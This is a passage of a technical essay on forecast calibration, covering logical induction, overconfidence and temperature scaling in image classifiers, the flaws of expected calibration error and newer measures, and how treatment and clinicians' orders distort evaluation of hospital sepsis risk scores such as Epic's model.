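Learning the frequency for a forecast value used n times adds at most 1 + ln n to the total squared error. For the 4,930 same-day forecasts of 20%, the correction would have reduced that error by 4,930 × 0.145², or about 104, and learning the frequency would have added back at most 9.5. The bound assumes that each outcome arrives before the next forecast, and here many cities reported at once, but the margin is wide. The recalibrator needs no theory of the weather, although all of her resolution comes from the forecaster she corrects. Calibration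 therefore mostly helps a reader interpret the numbers, and comparing forecasters' skill is a better way to decide whose knowledge of tomorrow's weather to trust.

### Logical induction

Dawid's forecaster has unlimited computing power, so she always knows what her own beliefs imply. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues study a reasoner with limited computing power, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has had time to prove or refute them. For example, it might assign 10% to the statement that a certain very distant digit of π is a 7. That is a sensible probability until the reasoner calculates the digit, even though the answer is already fixed.

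Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and each trader is a reasonably fast computer program that buys and sells shares according to the prices. A trader exploits the market if it has unlimited possible gains but only limited possible losses. They call the prices a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit the market, and they give an algorithm that produces such prices.

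The market's prices are calibrated because no trader can exploit them. Suppose the market kept pricing a recognisable series of statements at 0.7 when only half of them were true. A trader could sell one share each time, collect 0.7 and pay out 0.5 on average, and its gains would grow without limit. The average error over the series must therefore tend to zero when the truth of each statement becomes known before the next one comes up. Without such feedback, the average error must keep returning close to zero, but it may drift away in between, because a trader still waiting for old bets to pay out can't safely keep placing new ones. Feedback matters here for much the same reason as it did for Kadane and Lichtenstein's forecaster, but this guarantee concerns which statements are actually true, while Dawid's concerned only what the forecaster believes.

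A logical inductor also comes to trust its future beliefs. When it can't yet work out whether a statement is true, today's price for the statement is close to the price the inductor expects it to have next year. Today's price, conditional on next year's price being above 0.7, is at least about 0.7. The inductor therefore defers to its later prices, which will reflect more calculation, without needing to know what they will be.

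Garrabrant and colleagues even construct a counterpart to Oakes's rain. For each day, they define a statement that is true exactly when its own price on that day is below one half. The prices of these statements tend to one half, as the learning forecaster's predictions did. A trader who could tell prices just below one half from prices just above it would make a fortune, but no trader can make that distinction because the definition requires traders to respond gradually to small changes in price.

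All of these guarantees hold only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long convergence takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so its prices could be absurd for the first billion days.

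## Measuring and correcting overconfidence in image classifiers

Unlike a rain forecaster, an image classifier in use seldom gets prompt feedback, because nobody labels most of the photographs it sorts. Its developers therefore test its calibration on a fixed set of labelled images and, if necessary, correct its probabilities once before release. The classifier's predictions, like rain forecasts, can't change the outcomes they are tested against.

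### From overconfident to underconfident networks

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that neural networks had become more accurate but less well calibrated. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet classified 55% of the test images correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.049. ResNet classified 72% correctly, but its confidence was far above its accuracy, giving it an ECE of 0.165. Correcting ResNet's probabilities with temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, reduced its ECE to 0.013 without changing its accuracy.

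Guo and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence arises late in training. Developers train a classifier to minimise its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class, averaged over the training images. A large network eventually classifies almost all of those images correctly, and it can then lower the loss further only by becoming more confident. It still gets many new images wrong, so the extra confidence is unjustified on new images. In one training run, the log loss on test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. ECE was also higher in deeper and wider networks and in networks trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown that these features caused the higher ECE.

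Later networks did not follow this pattern. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer and colleagues, 2021) found that newer designs such as the Vision Transformer were both more accurate and better calibrated. Hekler and colleagues then tested still newer networks on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, and found underconfidence, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues had reported. ConvNeXt, for example, classified about 86.2% of the images correctly, but its confidence was too low for that accuracy.

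| Network and images | Accuracy | ECE before correction | ECE after temperature scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 55.1% | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |

Hekler and colleagues did not establish why the newer networks are underconfident. The cause could be their design, the very large image collections used for early training, or techniques that discourage extreme probabilities. The ImageNet results also did not hold on four collections of medical images. There, ResNet and ConvNeXt, which both detect local patterns, were better calibrated than two transformer networks, regardless of generation.

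For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, ranging from everyday photographs to mammograms. Classifiers built on foundation models, which other developers had trained on very large datasets, were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. These studies suggest that a network's age and accuracy are poor guides to whether its confidence is too high or too low, so developers have to measure calibration on their own task.

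There is less evidence about vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found persistent overconfidence in GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision, both since superseded. It cites another in which models stated nearly 100% confidence in objects that were not in the picture.

### Temperature scaling

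A classifier first computes a raw score z for each class, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number T before this step:

probability of class i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

At T = 1 these are the classifier's original probabilities. Suppose the scores for a photograph are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probability of a cat is 54.6/64.7, or 0.84. At T = 2 the scores become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.63.

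| T | Cat | Dog | Fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 |

Changing the temperature does not change which classes are more probable. The ratio of the probabilities of classes i and j is exp((z_i − z_j)/T), which is above 1 for any positive T whenever z_i is larger than z_j. The classifier therefore predicts the same class for each image, which is why ResNet's accuracy did not change.

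Developers choose T by running the trained network on labelled images that were not used in training and finding the value that gives the lowest log loss, without changing the network. Suppose a two-class classifier always gives its top answer log-odds of 4, which is a confidence of 98%, but only 88% of its answers are right. Its log loss is 0.50 at T = 1 and 0.37 at T = 2, where its confidence is 88%. Raising T further would make it underconfident and increase the loss. For an underconfident network, the best T is below 1, which makes its probabilities more extreme. The search takes a fraction of a second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective correction after training.

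With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change which of two images has the higher confidence, even though it never changes the order of classes within an image. Suppose one image has scores of 10, 9 and 0, and another has 10, 8 and 8. At a temperature of 1, their top answers have confidence 0.73 and 0.79, but at a temperature of 2 they have 0.62 and 0.58. A clinic that sends only its least confident image to a specialist would send the first image before the correction and the second after it.

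Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999 for classifiers with two classes, multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number, a, and adds another, b. Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 1/T and b = 0. Fitting b as well helps when the errors are asymmetric around 0.5. For the 100 forecasts in the first section, the best temperature still left an error, but a = 0.70 and b = −0.13 change the forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 to the observed frequencies, 0.25 and 0.70. Isotonic regression assumes only that the frequency never falls as the forecast rises. If four equally large groups with increasing forecasts have frequencies of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, it replaces the middle two with their average, 0.45.

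More flexible corrections can fit more kinds of error, but they also need more labelled images. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 images to correct ResNet, which had an ECE of 0.165 before correction. Isotonic regression, applied to each class separately, lowered the ECE to 0.050. An extension of Platt scaling with a full matrix of weights, about 10,100 parameters in total, raised it to 0.255. Hekler and colleagues found that a version of isotonic regression that preserves the top answer beat temperature scaling on ImageNet, but temperature scaling was more reliable on the medical images.

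### Two ways ECE misleads

Chance alone produces gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies. If a perfectly calibrated predictor gives a forecast of 0.5 to 50 cases, the number of events will differ from 25 by about 2.8 on average, so the expected gap is 0.056. ECE averages the absolute gaps across bins, so errors in different bins can't cancel, and a predictor whose bins are all like this one has an expected ECE of 0.056. With 5,000 cases in each bin, the expected ECE would be about 0.006.

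ResNet's uncorrected ECE of 0.165 is far too large to be due to chance. Guo and colleagues used 10,000 test images and 15 bins, and with those numbers a perfectly calibrated classifier of the same accuracy would have an average ECE of at most about 0.014. The corrected ECE of 0.013 could therefore be mostly noise. On the same images, temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.0126 and a slightly more flexible method had an ECE of 0.0132, a difference too small to show which method is better.

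ECE can also jump after a tiny change in the forecasts. Suppose two inputs are equally common, and one is always positive while the other never is. A predictor that assigns 0.5 to both is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. If it instead assigns 0.49 to the positive input and 0.51 to the negative one, and we score each forecast value separately, the observed frequency of positives is 1 at 0.49 and 0 at 0.51. Both gaps are 0.51, so the ECE rises to 0.51 even though each forecast moved by only 0.01.

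Sorting the forecasts into bins does not reliably remove the jump. Ten equal bins have a boundary at 0.5, so the two forecasts fall in different bins and the ECE is still 0.51. With fifteen, both fall in the middle bin, where the average forecast and the frequency are both 0.5, so the ECE is 0. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) discusses a similar example in which the measured error swings back and forth as the number of bins alternates between odd and even. More test images would not help, because the jump comes from the definition of the measure.

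### Newer measures and what they promise

A debiased estimate deals with chance by subtracting the part of the gap that it is expected to contribute. This is easiest with squared gaps. If a bin has n cases, forecast p, true frequency π and observed frequency f, then

expected value of (f − p)² = (π − p)² + π(1 − π)/n.

The last term comes from chance, and f(1 − f)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of it. For the 100 forecasts in the first section, subtracting this estimate from each squared gap lowers the reliability term from 0.007 to about 0.003, so more than half of that forecaster's apparent miscalibration is what we'd expect from chance. The corrected figure estimates the true reliability term. Gopalan and Hu show that if someone's payoff is 1 minus the squared error of her own estimate, this term is exactly what she loses on average by using the forecasts unadjusted. However, debiasing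 does not fix the jump.

Smooth calibration error removes the jump. Suppose a gambler sees each forecast p and chooses a stake w(p) between −1 and 1, which pays w(p) × (Y − p). If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, no staking rule makes money on average. Gopalan and Hu, like *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025), in effect define ECE as the most that any such rule can earn on average. Smooth calibration error allows only rules whose stakes change no faster than the forecast. In the example, an unrestricted gambler stakes 1 on the forecast of 0.49 and −1 on 0.51 and earns 0.51 per case. Under the smooth restriction, her two stakes can differ by at most 0.02, so she earns only about 0.005 per case. The traders in logical induction face much the same restriction.

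Distance from calibration measures how far the forecasts would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. Here the distance is 0.01, because the predictor could output 0.5 for both inputs. A record of forecasts and outcomes doesn't fully determine this distance, since it doesn't show which other calibrated predictors are possible for the same inputs. Gopalan and Hu construct two predictors with identical records but different distances. When one distance is 0.1, the other can be 0.02 or less. Smooth calibration error, which evaluators can compute efficiently, is within a factor of two of the smallest distance consistent with the record.

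Calibration decision loss is the most that anyone could lose by trusting a model's forecasts instead of making the best possible use of them, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier forecasts 0.49 for every positive input and 0.51 for every negative one, and a user gets 1 for guessing correctly whether an input is positive and 0 otherwise. If she trusts the forecasts, she guesses "no" at 0.49 and "yes" at 0.51, and is always wrong. If she knew the classifier's record, she could reverse every guess and always be right. The decision loss is therefore 1, the largest possible value.

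| Measure | Value for forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 | What a small value promises someone who decides by the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECE | 0.51 | If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, she loses at most twice the ECE by trusting the forecast |
| Smooth calibration error | 0.005 | She loses little if her response to the forecast is gradual or partly random |
| Distance from calibration | 0.01 | The forecasts are close to calibrated ones, but she can still lose a lot at a sharp threshold |
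| Calibration decision loss | 1 | She loses at most this amount, whatever the decision |

The measures disagree because they suit different uses of the forecast. Changing the forecast from 0.50 to 0.49 badly harms the guesses of someone who uses a cutoff of exactly 0.5, and ECE correctly reflects this. But if she adds a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 to the forecast before comparing it with 0.5, she guesses correctly 45% of the time, close to the 50% she would get from the perfectly calibrated forecast. Few people act on differences of one percentage point, so the smooth measure seems more accurate for most users, though not for an automated system with a fixed threshold.

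ECE often overstates the harm, too. Gopalan and Hu show that decision loss is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE. If ConvNeXt's ECE of 0.094 is accurate, the greatest loss for someone deciding whether to accept its answers is between 0.009 and 0.188. The lower end is possible when the forecasts are spread out, because any one threshold then lies between the forecast and the true frequency for only a few images.

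None of these measures stops a developer from improving the score by discarding information. Suppose a classifier can separate two equally common kinds of image, with 30% and 70% chances of being positive, and is tested on 100 images. Honest forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7 put about 50 images in each bin and have an expected ECE of 0.052 from chance alone. Forecasting 0.5 for every image puts all 100 in one bin and lowers the expected ECE to 0.040. Debiasing removes this advantage but leaves the two sets of forecasts tied at zero. The Brier score, which is proper, does separate them, with an expected score of 0.21 for the honest forecasts and 0.25 for the constant forecast (lower is better).

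Gopalan and Hu point out that the payoff from choosing the best action for each forecast is itself a proper scoring rule. A person who knows her own payoffs can therefore compare classifiers by the average payoff she would have received, and a developer can't expect to improve that average by misreporting. Misreporting can lower decision loss, however, because decision loss compares her payoff only with the best she could have done with the same forecasts. A classifier that assigns 0.5 to every image in the example has a decision loss of zero even though it is almost useless.

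Gopalan and Hu conclude that no existing measure has every desirable property. Smooth calibration error is stable and easy to estimate, but it doesn't extend well to many classes, so someone testing an ImageNet classifier would have to apply it only to the top answer. Decision loss gives the strongest guarantee, but like ECE it can change abruptly when predictions change slightly, and it needs many cases to estimate. Reporting ECE with a Brier score, as Roschewitz and colleagues do, is sensible for now because the Brier score needs no bins and covers all the classes.

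### When the images change

Guo and colleagues assumed that the images used for training, correction and testing all came from the same source. In use, the images often differ, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or a camera gets dirty. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under such changes. According to Hekler and colleagues, earlier studies consistently found that calibration worsened along with accuracy as the change became more severe.

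Hekler and colleagues repeated this kind of test with 19 types of damage to the ImageNet pictures, such as fog and blur, at five levels of severity. The older networks again became more overconfident. The newer ones also became less accurate, but their ECE fell because they had started out underconfident and damage tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy. Temperature scaling fitted on ordinary images removed that initial underconfidence. For a network called EVA, it raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of damage and 0.034 at the fifth, compared with no correction.

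A two-class example shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 82% on every image and is right about 90% of the time. A temperature of 0.68 raises its confidence to 90%, matching its accuracy. Then the camera lens gets dirty, and accuracy drops to 80% while the raw scores stay the same. The corrected confidence is now 10 percentage points too high, while the uncorrected confidence would have been 2 points too high. The correction would still help the overconfident classifier described earlier, which had 98% confidence and 88% accuracy. If its accuracy fell to 70%, its confidence would be 18 points too high with the correction and 28 points too high without it.

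The newer networks lost their advantage when Hekler and colleagues retrained them on photographs of skin lesions and then damaged the photographs. Calibration worsened along with accuracy, as it had for older networks. Hekler and colleagues infer that the robustness on ImageNet came from early training on huge numbers of similar pictures rather than from the networks' design.

Roschewitz and colleagues looked for corrections that still work after real changes, such as a different scanner or a different group of patients. For single classifiers, the most effective addition was to include photographs of textures, unrelated to the task and about a tenth as numerous as the ordinary images, in the set used to fit the correction. With these extra images, temperature scaling did at least as well under changed conditions as a method designed for such changes. On several tasks, though, calibration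 on unchanged images got worse. The extra images probably lower the corrected confidence, which helps only if the classifier would otherwise be overconfident.

Averaging the probabilities of several classifiers also improved calibration on both changed and unchanged images. Correcting each classifier before averaging worked better on changed images, while correcting the average worked better on unchanged ones. With averaging, the texture photographs often made calibration worse. Choosing well between these options requires some idea of the conditions in which the classifier will be used.

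The correction is thus only as good as the labelled cases used to fit it. Suppose a developer fits the temperature of the overconfident two-class classifier on its own training images, where 99.5% of its answers are right. Its 98% confidence looks too low there, so the best temperature is about 0.76, which raises the confidence to 99.5%. But the classifier is right on only 88% of new images, so the correction makes its overconfidence worse. This is leakage, because the network had already learned the answers to the images used to fit the temperature. Hekler and colleagues guarded against a subtler form of leakage by excluding from their tests every damaged copy of a picture they had used to fit a correction.

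A hospital with a new scanner can refit the temperature on images from that scanner once someone has labelled them. With 100 labelled images, the standard error of an accuracy near 88% is about three percentage points. Temperatures from 1.7 to 2.3 would give confidences from 91% down to 85%, all within one standard error of that accuracy. That is good enough for many purposes and much better than leaving the confidence at 98%. The hospital would need new labelled images after the next change of scanner or any further training of the network, including training on the network's own answers.

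## Hospital risk scores when treatment changes the outcome

A prediction can change a patient's outcome by affecting treatment, unlike a prediction about the weather or the label on a photograph. A hospital risk score can also reflect doctors' suspicions through information in the patient's record, such as test orders.

Sepsis risk scores have both problems. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so hospitals want a warning before the damage is obvious.

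### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, Epic Systems released a sepsis score that runs inside the record-keeping software it sells to hospitals. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes the score as a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient and converts the total into a number from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 20 minutes. Epic suggests alerting staff at a score between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

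Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), they examined 38,455 hospitalisations and found poor discrimination and calibration. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model sent an alert for nearly one in five patients, only 12% of whom had sepsis, and it missed 67% of the patients who developed it. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

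The 12% doesn't by itself show miscalibration, because the alert threshold was only 6 out of 100. The score's scale is also unclear. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes Epic's description of the score as "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis".

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap in AUROC to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes fail to do.

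### Doctors' suspicion in the inputs

Kamran and colleagues then asked how much of the model's accuracy depended on doctors already suspecting sepsis. They studied 77,582 adult hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They gave each hospitalisation the highest score it had reached before a cut-off, and compared several cut-offs. Some cut-offs were the times of orders for blood cultures, lactate tests, antibiotics or intravenous fluids, any of which may mean a doctor already suspects sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

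| Scores counted | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Whole stay, until discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before an order for fluids | 0.61 |
| Before the first order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| Before an order for blood cultures | 0.53 |
| Before the first order for blood cultures or lactate | 0.49 |
| Before any of the four orders | 0.47 |

The model did no better than chance on scores from before any of the four orders. About 5% of the patients it flagged in that period developed sepsis, the same share as among all patients, and it flagged only one in five of the patients who developed sepsis. Its results over the whole stay look excellent, but they include many scores from after the patient already had sepsis.

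Blood cultures made the largest difference of any single order. A doctor orders one when she suspects an infection in the blood, and the order appears in the record long before the result does. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis, and that doctors order cultures for 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. A model that uses only the order can assign a 40% risk to patients with one and 1.1% (10 out of 900) to the rest. On the completed records, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.87. But a doctor who checks the score before deciding whether to order a culture will see a risk of 1.1% for every patient. At that point the AUROC is 0.5, and the predicted risk is far too low, since 5% of the patients will develop sepsis.

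This kind of leakage can therefore spoil calibration as well as discrimination. Kamran and colleagues measured only discrimination, so their results don't show whether Epic's scores were too high or too low before treatment began.

Some of the drop in AUROC occurs because less information is available early in a stay. To separate this effect from the effect of doctors' orders, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before the first order, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15 over the same interval. The difference of 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much Epic's model gained from using doctors' orders, and it is considerably smaller than the headline drop.

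### One patient, many scores

Because the Epic model produces three scores an hour, an evaluator has to decide which ones to count. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) compares three strategies, using a neural network trained on American intensive care records and run on 40,132 admissions in Berlin. Continuous evaluation counts every hourly score and checks whether sepsis began within the next six hours. Peak-score evaluation uses each patient's highest score, as Kamran and colleagues did. Fixed-horizon evaluation uses a single score from a set time before onset.

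The continuous AUROC in Berlin was 0.67. The peak-score result was similar, and the fixed-horizon result was 0.61. The network had reached 0.84 on American test records, so the move to Berlin lowered AUROC more than any change of strategy did. The network's inputs included indicators of which measurements were missing, which can encode local habits, according to the study. For example, a missing lactate test suggests that no doctor was worried enough to order one. Doctors in Berlin may order tests for different reasons, which may explain some of the drop.

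Peak scores also depend on the length of the stay. If a patient without sepsis has an independent 2% chance of a falsely high score each hour, the chance of at least one is 38% in a day and 97% in a week. To compensate, an evaluator can match each patient without sepsis to one who developed it, and ignore the first patient's scores after the point in the stay when the second fell ill. In Berlin, this raised the peak-score AUROC.

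Kamran and colleagues describe no such matching. Their patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours and so probably had far more chances to get a high score. This could explain why the AUROC before treatment was only 0.47. An AUROC below 0.5 means that patients with sepsis tended to have lower peak scores than the others. If so, 0.47 is a somewhat low estimate of the model's performance in that period.

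Using each patient's peak score can also make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose 100 patients arrive with a 10% risk of sepsis, and a test then raises the risk to 20% for 50 of them and lowers it to zero for the rest. Ten patients develop sepsis, all from the 20% group, so the scores were calibrated both before and after the test. But the 50 patients whose risk fell to zero still have a peak score of 10%, and none of them develops sepsis, so the ECE of the peak scores is 0.05.

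### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital system trains it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 still used the first version.

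In a test on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, the new version had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version's range was still 0.80 to 0.90 with only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, so it seems to depend much less on the doctors' suspicion.

The outcome itself still depends on what doctors do. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ damage, a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. The alerts were live, so an alert could prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which would help the patient meet the definition. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, but they found that recorded sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels.

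In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff during 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in and around Massachusetts. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. It did not fall when they kept only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, but fell to 0.75 when they kept only those from before the first lactate order.

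Calibration was less impressive. The ECE for Sepsis-3 was 0.05. Only 2.9% of patients developed it, so giving every patient a risk of zero would have given a lower ECE, 0.029. Two other definitions of sepsis had lower rates, 2.0% and 1.2%, and higher ECEs, 0.06 and 0.07. For each definition, the ECE and the rate add up to about 0.08, as we would expect if the average score were about 8 out of 100 and the scores were too high almost everywhere. The definition with the worst ECE also had the best AUROC, 0.94.

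Dutta and colleagues took each patient's highest score, which may account for part of this error. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem by counting a patient from the first score above a threshold. For each health system, they chose the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases. If a score gives each patient's actual risk at every moment, at least 37% of the patients who reach a score of 37 should go on to develop sepsis.

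| Health system | Threshold | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% |

Every share is below its threshold, by 12 points at Emory and 15 at MetroHealth. Treatment that followed the alerts may have prevented some cases, but to explain the gap at Emory, it would have had to prevent about a third of them. In Dutta and colleagues' silent test, where alerts could not prompt treatment, the share never exceeded 50%, even at very high thresholds. Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Staff can still use such a score to decide whom to see first, but they shouldn't read it as a percentage.

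### A correct score that looks overconfident

Treatment can make a correct score look overconfident, and retraining can then make the score wrong. Suppose a score gives 100 patients a 40% risk of organ failure, and 40 of them would develop it without treatment. Staff treat all 100, which halves the risk, and 20 develop organ failure. The score now looks overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The hospital then retrains the score on these records, and similar patients now get a risk of 20%, which is correct if they are treated. But if the doctors treat only patients with a risk above 30%, they will leave the next 100 untreated, and 40 will develop organ failure. Retraining again raises the score to 40%, the doctors resume treatment, and cases of organ failure fall back to 20. Each version matches the records it was trained on but is wrong by 20 points for the next patients. As with Oakes's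 rain, no fixed forecast can be right, because any forecast above 30% leads to a frequency of 20% and any other forecast leads to 40%.

The doctors could escape the cycle if they knew whether the score described risk with or without treatment. A patient with a 20% risk under treatment and a 40% risk without it still needs the treatment. The 30% threshold makes sense only for the risk without treatment, but retraining changed which risk the score described, and no one was told.

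### Predictions that harm patients and come true

Doctors sometimes give a treatment to the patients with the best prospects instead of those at the highest risk. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a cancer centre that uses radiotherapy to ease symptoms at the end of life. The centre has been treating everyone and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and stops treating patients with poor predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients radiotherapy would have helped.

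Suppose that 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast ones survive for six months with treatment. Without treatment, the rate stays at 60% for slow tumours but falls to 20% for fast ones. The model is calibrated on the old records, and the centre treats only patients with predicted survival above 50%. With 100 patients of each kind, the new policy causes 20 additional deaths. The model's AUROC nonetheless rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

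The earlier example can be extended with another 100 patients who have a 10% risk of organ failure and receive no treatment. Treating the high-risk group prevents 20 cases but brings the two groups' rates of organ failure closer together, so the AUROC falls.

| | Warning of organ failure | Rationing of radiotherapy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast for the affected group | 40% develop organ failure | 40% survive |
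| Observed after the policy changed | 20% | 20% |
| AUROC before and after | 0.70, then 0.60 | 0.60, then 0.71 |
| Effect per 100 affected patients | 20 fewer cases | 20 more deaths |

An evaluator who looked only at AUROC would keep the harmful model and withdraw the helpful one. A calibration check would find a 20-point gap in the same direction for both models, so it wouldn't show which one helped. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs to know whether the outcome is desirable and how doctors treated these patients before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects, and found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1 even when the treatment was beneficial on average and its effect was not extreme.

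The paper also proves that if a model is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated after doctors start using it, then for each kind of patient either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the outcome. It concludes that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

The simplified setting has one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and two kinds of patients. Before the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose forecast is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Because the new policy treats the two kinds differently, they must have different forecasts. If both forecasts are calibrated in both periods, each kind of patient has the same outcome rate before and after, so any change in treatment did not affect those rates.

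The average of calibrated forecasts equals the share of patients who have the outcome. So if the model is calibrated in both periods and the mix of patients does not change, the total number of outcomes cannot change either, however many kinds of patient or treatment there are.

The model may still have been useful, however. Suppose radiotherapy did nothing for patients with fast tumours, and the model led the centre to stop giving it to them. Their survival would be the same and the model would stay calibrated, but they would avoid the side effects, which was the reason for using the model.

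The result also applies only to the comparison between a model and whatever came before it. If a hospital replaces one sepsis score with another and doctors treat the same patients as before, the new score may be calibrated both before and after the switch. Both scores could still be saving lives compared with having no score.

In practice, calibration checks are also too imprecise to show that a score had no effect on outcomes. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk, and the score leads doctors to treat 50 more of them, halving those patients' risk. This prevents 10 cases and lowers the observed frequency to 39%. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the score would still look calibrated.

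### Estimating the risk without treatment

If doctors read a score as the risk without treatment, the hospital can't check it by dropping treated patients from the data, because the untreated patients are often healthier.

Suppose 200 patients have a score of 40%. Half have low blood pressure and an untreated risk of 60%, while the other half have normal blood pressure and an untreated risk of 20%. The score is therefore calibrated for the group as a whole. Doctors treat 80 of the patients with low blood pressure and 20 of the others.

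| | Low blood pressure | Normal blood pressure | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated patients | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Cases among them | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Weight per patient | 5 | 1.25 | |
| Weighted patients | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Weighted cases | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Only 28% of the 100 untreated patients fall ill, so the predicted risk of 40% looks 12 points too high if the evaluation drops the treated patients. Including them doesn't fix the problem. If treatment halves their risk, 26 of the 100 treated patients also fall ill, and the frequency among all 200 is 27%, which is 13 points below the prediction.

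*Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, a simulation study, describes a correction called inverse probability weighting. The evaluator first estimates each patient's chance of receiving treatment, e, from the facts in the record, usually with a logistic regression. She then drops the treated patients and gives each untreated patient a weight of

w = 1 / (1 − e).

A patient with low blood pressure had an 80% chance of treatment, so each untreated patient has a weight of 5 and represents herself and four treated patients. The weighted frequency is 80 out of 200, which is the correct 40%.

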